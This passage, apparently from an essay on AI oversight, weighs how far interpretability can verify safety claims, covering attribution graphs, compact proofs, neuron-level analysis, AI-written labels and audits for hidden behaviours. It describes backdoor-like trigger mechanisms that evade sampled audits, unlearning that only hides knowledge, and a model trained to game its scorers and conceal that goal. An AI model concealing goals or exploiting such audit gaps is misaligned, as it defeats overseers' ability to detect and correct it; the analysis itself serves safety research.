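Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph to four sizes. The prompt was "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Completeness is roughly the share of influence on the graph's nodes that comes from features still in the graph, with important nodes counting for more.

| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
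| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the number of nodes from 236 to 137 lowered completeness by only 4 points. Cutting it from 55 to 27 lowered completeness by 12 points, about ten times as much per node removed.

The earlier estimate was that an overseer can check about 17 to 130 steps if one in a hundred is flawed. If each node counts as one step, the 55-node graph falls within that range and the 236-node graph exceeds it. This count understates the work of checking a graph, because it ignores the connections and assumes that the reader already knows the terms, when in practice every label is a new concept.

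The contributions in these graphs simply add up, so a reader can judge them one at a time without losing information. The limit of about four interacting parts therefore doesn't rule out the graphs, even though dozens of features can feed into a single feature. The researchers made the contributions additive by holding the attention patterns fixed, so the graphs don't show how the model computed where to attend.

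An attribution graph can omit the step that most needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and gave it three options, of which (B) was 1945. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on the text following "(B)", but it didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The graph was easy to read partly because it omitted this step.

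The error nodes can hide important steps too. When the researchers scrambled the spelling and capital letters of a request for password-stealing software, the model still refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. This gap matters for safety because attackers often write unusual prompts on purpose.

The simplified diagrams that readers see are smaller than the pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams omit necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". An overseer who receives only the diagram therefore has no measure of how complete it is.

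Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small subgraph of a model, mostly from the early layers, can reconstruct the model's probabilities for its most likely next words. Such a subgraph could help explain what the model usually does. But safety arguments are often about rare behaviour, and a subgraph that reproduces the probabilities of likely words may omit whatever produces an unlikely one.

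### Proofs that put a number on an explanation

For very small models, researchers can measure the trade-off between an explanation's size and its faithfulness exactly. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues did so in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small models to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved a lower bound on each model's accuracy.

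There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof uses an explanation, for example that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it. If the proof shows that this holds for a whole class of lists, it doesn't have to check each one. But it has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out.

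The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. But making a proof shorter generally weakened its guarantee.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies small, patternless errors as a major obstacle to such proofs. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each somewhere between −0.1 and +0.1. If they are independent, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.6 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way and adding up to 10, which could be enough to destroy the guarantee.

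In a follow-up from the same year, Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. They used their explanation to construct a proof that ran three times faster than checking every case. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The explanations from previous papers gave no useful guarantee on their own. They may have been partly right but were too incomplete to support a proof.

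There are 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements, so 95% accuracy still allows 720 wrong answers. A language model is far harder to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-word prompts, too many to test, so a proof would have to depend almost entirely on the explanation. Someone would also have to define "dangerous" formally, and if the definition were wrong, the proof, like a misunderstood Lean theorem, would not mean what people think it means.

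### From one refusal to the whole model

Suppose a company explains the bleach refusal and wants to conclude that its model won't help anyone make a poison. The argument needs at least six claims.

| Claim | How an overseer could check it |
|---|---|
| The company studied the same model that it plans to release | Compare the files |
| The features mean what their labels say | Read text that activates each feature, including unusual and weak cases |
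| These features caused this refusal | Switch them off and see whether the output changes as predicted |
| The same mechanism handles similar requests | Repeat the test on a sample of new prompts |
| Nothing else in the model would help make a poison | Survey the whole model |
| The survey would have recognised such a mechanism | Plant hidden mechanisms and count how many the survey finds |

A person can check the claims about one refusal fairly well. Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of check on the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if the Texas features played no part.

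But the same graph contained a shortcut that led from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas. The two-step explanation was true but incomplete. An overseer who had confirmed it might wrongly expect the model to fail whenever the Texas step failed. In a safety argument, the equivalent mistake is to find one mechanism that blocks a behaviour and overlook another that can produce it.

Some of these tests are also weaker than they look. Ameisen and colleagues set up their interventions in a way that nearly guarantees that changing one feature will have the predicted direct effect on the next. Tests that could have failed, such as whether the final output changes, are more informative. They also compared how the substitute and the original model responded to a change. The responses were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over subsequent layers, so a long chain of steps deserves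 less trust than a short one.

The labels need a separate check, because researchers can find patterns where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard analysis found "social emotions" in a dead salmon. An overseer could ask the company to run its method on a randomised copy of the model. If the results look just as meaningful, the original explanation is very weak evidence of how the model works.

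Sampling new prompts can support a claim about similar requests, provided the sample resembles what real users and attackers write, but it doesn't support a claim about the rest of the model. An attribution graph normally includes only features active on its prompt. A mechanism that is active only when a particular trigger phrase appears could be missing from the graph of every prompt without that phrase, so explaining thousands of ordinary refusals might never reveal it.

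### Checking a sample of components

The company might instead examine the model's components directly. If an expert checks 300 features picked at random and finds nothing wrong with any of them, the company can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, by the calculation used earlier for planted errors. This is useful for estimating how often labels are wrong. But in a model with 30 million features, a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 300,000 faults, and the sample doesn't show which features have them.

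A sample of 300 features out of 30 million is almost no use for finding one hidden mechanism. If the mechanism depends on a single feature, the chance that the sample includes it is one in 100,000. If it uses 50 features, the chance of including at least one is about one in 2,000. To have a 95% chance of including a particular feature, the company would have to examine 28.5 million of them. At a minute each, this would take one person more than 200 years of full-time work.

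The expert would also have to recognise the problem. A feature that is part of a hidden mechanism may have a harmless-sounding label because it usually does something harmless. Two features can be harmless separately but dangerous together, as the Nimrod's hot duct and refuelling equipment were. Checking every pair among thirty million features would mean checking about 450 trillion pairs.

A targeted search should do much better than a random sample. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron before the extra training. This helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had hidden in the model. Someone with a trustworthy earlier version can therefore concentrate on what has changed. The method helps less if the earlier version already had the dangerous behaviour.

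Their other case study shows why it can be worth looking inside a model after its behaviour has improved. They examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it. An overseer who only asked the models questions could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

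### Neurons may be easier to read than researchers thought

Researchers began using substitute models because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron might respond to several unrelated things, apparently because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. If neurons turned out to be interpretable, an overseer could do without the substitute model and its error nodes, and would have fewer new concepts to learn.

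Several results from 2026 suggest this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as compact as circuits made of learned features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction is called a "pole". *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that in the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

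In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output, not only what activates them. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related ideas.

The 90% figure is rough. Cammarata says it depends on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak activity, and warns against relying on it too heavily. The remainder is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, and so 3.3 million poles, of which 2 to 4% is roughly 65,000 to 130,000. These poles may not matter much to a claim about what the model usually does, but they are an obvious place to look when checking a claim that it contains no dangerous mechanism.

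A model may also use too many neurons for a person to check. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92% of the neuron activity they measured in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each word or word fragment, and the largest needed about 286,000. An overseer who spent ten seconds on each of those 286,000 neurons would need about 800 hours.

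These numbers are consistent with the hundred neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement. Arora and colleagues kept only what mattered for one narrow behaviour, whereas inneratom-ai kept everything the model needed to predict text nearly as well as before. An explanation of a single behaviour may be small enough for a person to check, even though a description of everything the model does on one word is too large.

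So the neuron findings probably reduce the number of new concepts and remove one source of unfaithfulness, but they do much less to shorten explanations. They also may not apply to every model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know whether the techniques work on leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

### When AI writes the labels

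Researchers increasingly use AI to label neurons because there are millions of them, too many to label by hand. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Another model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Simulating a neuron's strong activity from its description also undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

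This is a better test than asking people whether a label sounds right, because a wrong description should make wrong predictions. But when a neuron is rarely active, a description that scores 95% can still flag mostly the wrong passages. Suppose a neuron is active in 10 of 10,000 passages, and a description flags 95% of those and 5% of the others. It would flag 9 or 10 passages correctly and about 500 by mistake. Someone who wanted to know exactly when the neuron mattered would need a much more precise description.

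A description can also leave out what an overseer needs to know. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the name "John" to a model's output both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention John. An overseer relying on it would have learned something about the neuron's inputs but not what the neuron does.

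People make such mistakes too. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automated ones, but they themselves mislabelled some features even for simple addition. They labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it was actually for "adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9". They could discover the mistake because they could test the feature on every two-digit sum. There is no complete list of situations in which a model might refuse a request, so similar mistakes about refusal features would be much harder to find.

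Even when few labels are wrong, a large graph can easily contain a wrong one. The chance that a 55-node graph has no wrong labels is about 58% if 1% of labels are wrong, and about 6% if 5% are. An overseer who accepts AI-written labels therefore needs to know how often they are wrong, which somebody has to measure on features whose function is already known.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a more ambitious method, which translates a model's internal activity directly into sentences. One AI describes the activity in words, another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description, and both are rewarded for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was in a test without saying so.

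These explanations are very easy to read, which removes most of the difficulty of new concepts. But the researchers acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, so two AIs could in principle reconstruct the activity accurately from a sentence that means something different to a human reader. The researchers confirmed their audit findings with independent methods, and an overseer would need to do the same before relying on an important sentence.

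When an AI labels features, people no longer have to label each one, but they still have to decide whether the labelling system is accurate enough, on which kinds of feature, and what counts as dangerous. This saves a lot of work, because one good measurement of the system's accuracy can cover millions of labels. However, one undetected weakness in the system can affect all of them.

### Explanations that only a machine reads

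The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to remove the human reader from this process. It is looking for explanations of a model's behaviour that a computer can find and evaluate, even if they are far too large for a person to understand. Like a proof checker, this approach avoids a human reader's limits on interacting parts, length and new concepts.

ARC doesn't expect ordinary proofs to work for large models, so it studies heuristic explanations, which assume that quantities are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For the 100 small effects in the earlier example, a proof has to allow for a total as large as 10, while a heuristic explanation would estimate a typical total of about 0.6. If someone showed that half the effects always move together, the estimate would go up.

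The estimate can be badly wrong when the explanation misses a connection. Suppose a model has two internal safeguards, and each fails on one prompt in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail on one prompt in a million. If the same trigger phrase causes every failure, both fail together on one prompt in 1,000. The explanation would have to include a hidden mechanism like this for the estimate to be right.

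One proposed use of interpretability is to explain how a model produces its normal behaviour, then raise an alarm when it produces an output in some other way. The computer would only have to detect that the explanation didn't cover the output, without identifying the new mechanism. People would still have to choose which examples count as normal and how unusual an output has to be before someone investigates.

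It is unclear whether this will work. Lean has exact rules for what counts as a proof, whereas ARC is still trying to work out what makes a heuristic explanation good enough. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways to estimate the probability of very rare outputs from small language models. Extrapolating from a model's internal activity gave better estimates than running random prompts, but searching for prompts that made the output more likely gave the best estimates.

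### How much weight should interpretability carry?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has the most ambitious hopes for interpretability as a check people can use. In a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he compared it to a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and argued that it should independently test whether alignment training has worked. He set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

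The best argument for this view is that training on human approval can select for errors that people miss in a model's answers, but doesn't directly reward the model for making its internal activity look harmless. This advantage would shrink if developers trained models to pass interpretability tests. Even without such training, it isn't guaranteed, since Wen and colleagues tried a probe on a model trained for approval and it did little better than chance.

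Some evidence shows that such tests can find real problems. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers and to conceal this goal. The model tended not to admit the goal when asked, but interpretability methods revealed features related to it. A person can follow up a finding like this with other tests, but it is much harder to interpret the result when the same methods find nothing.

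Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability won't reliably detect a deceptive AI but is still worth using as one layer of protection among several. A layer adds more protection if it catches problems that the others miss. Interpretability has a good chance of doing so, because it uses different evidence than tests that only look at what a model writes.

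That evidence may be becoming more valuable, because an overseer can learn less from reading a model's reasoning when the model writes less of it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical. They argued in 2025 that the search for mechanisms is misguided, because a large model may be too complex for any explanation to be both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. They prefer to study and control broad patterns of activity across the model. Larger models have more neurons, and graphs become less complete when researchers make them readable. Both facts support their argument.

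Their objection is stronger against a claim about the whole model than against an explanation of one output. The swap from Texas to California is good evidence of a particular step, whatever else the model contains. Researchers could describe even Claude's unusual method of addition. When it adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the total while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the one, so in this case interpretability corrected a false explanation.

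The leading teams have moved towards more limited goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe their team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to aim mainly to understand models' mechanisms fully and now focuses more on catching and investigating misbehaviour. A safety case written now can't count on full understanding, though neither change proves that it is impossible.

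A safety case could still claim a measured success rate for a search for hidden mechanisms. Suppose a company trains 30 copies of its model, each with a different hidden behaviour, and a separate team finds 27 of them. The estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 98%. If the company thought there was a 10% chance that its real model had a hidden behaviour of the same kind, finding nothing would lower that chance to about 1%, or to about 3% if the true detection rate were 73%.

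The words "of the same kind" matter because a behaviour that researchers add through brief extra training may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually throughout training. Nobody has a collection of hidden behaviours that arose naturally to compare with the added ones.
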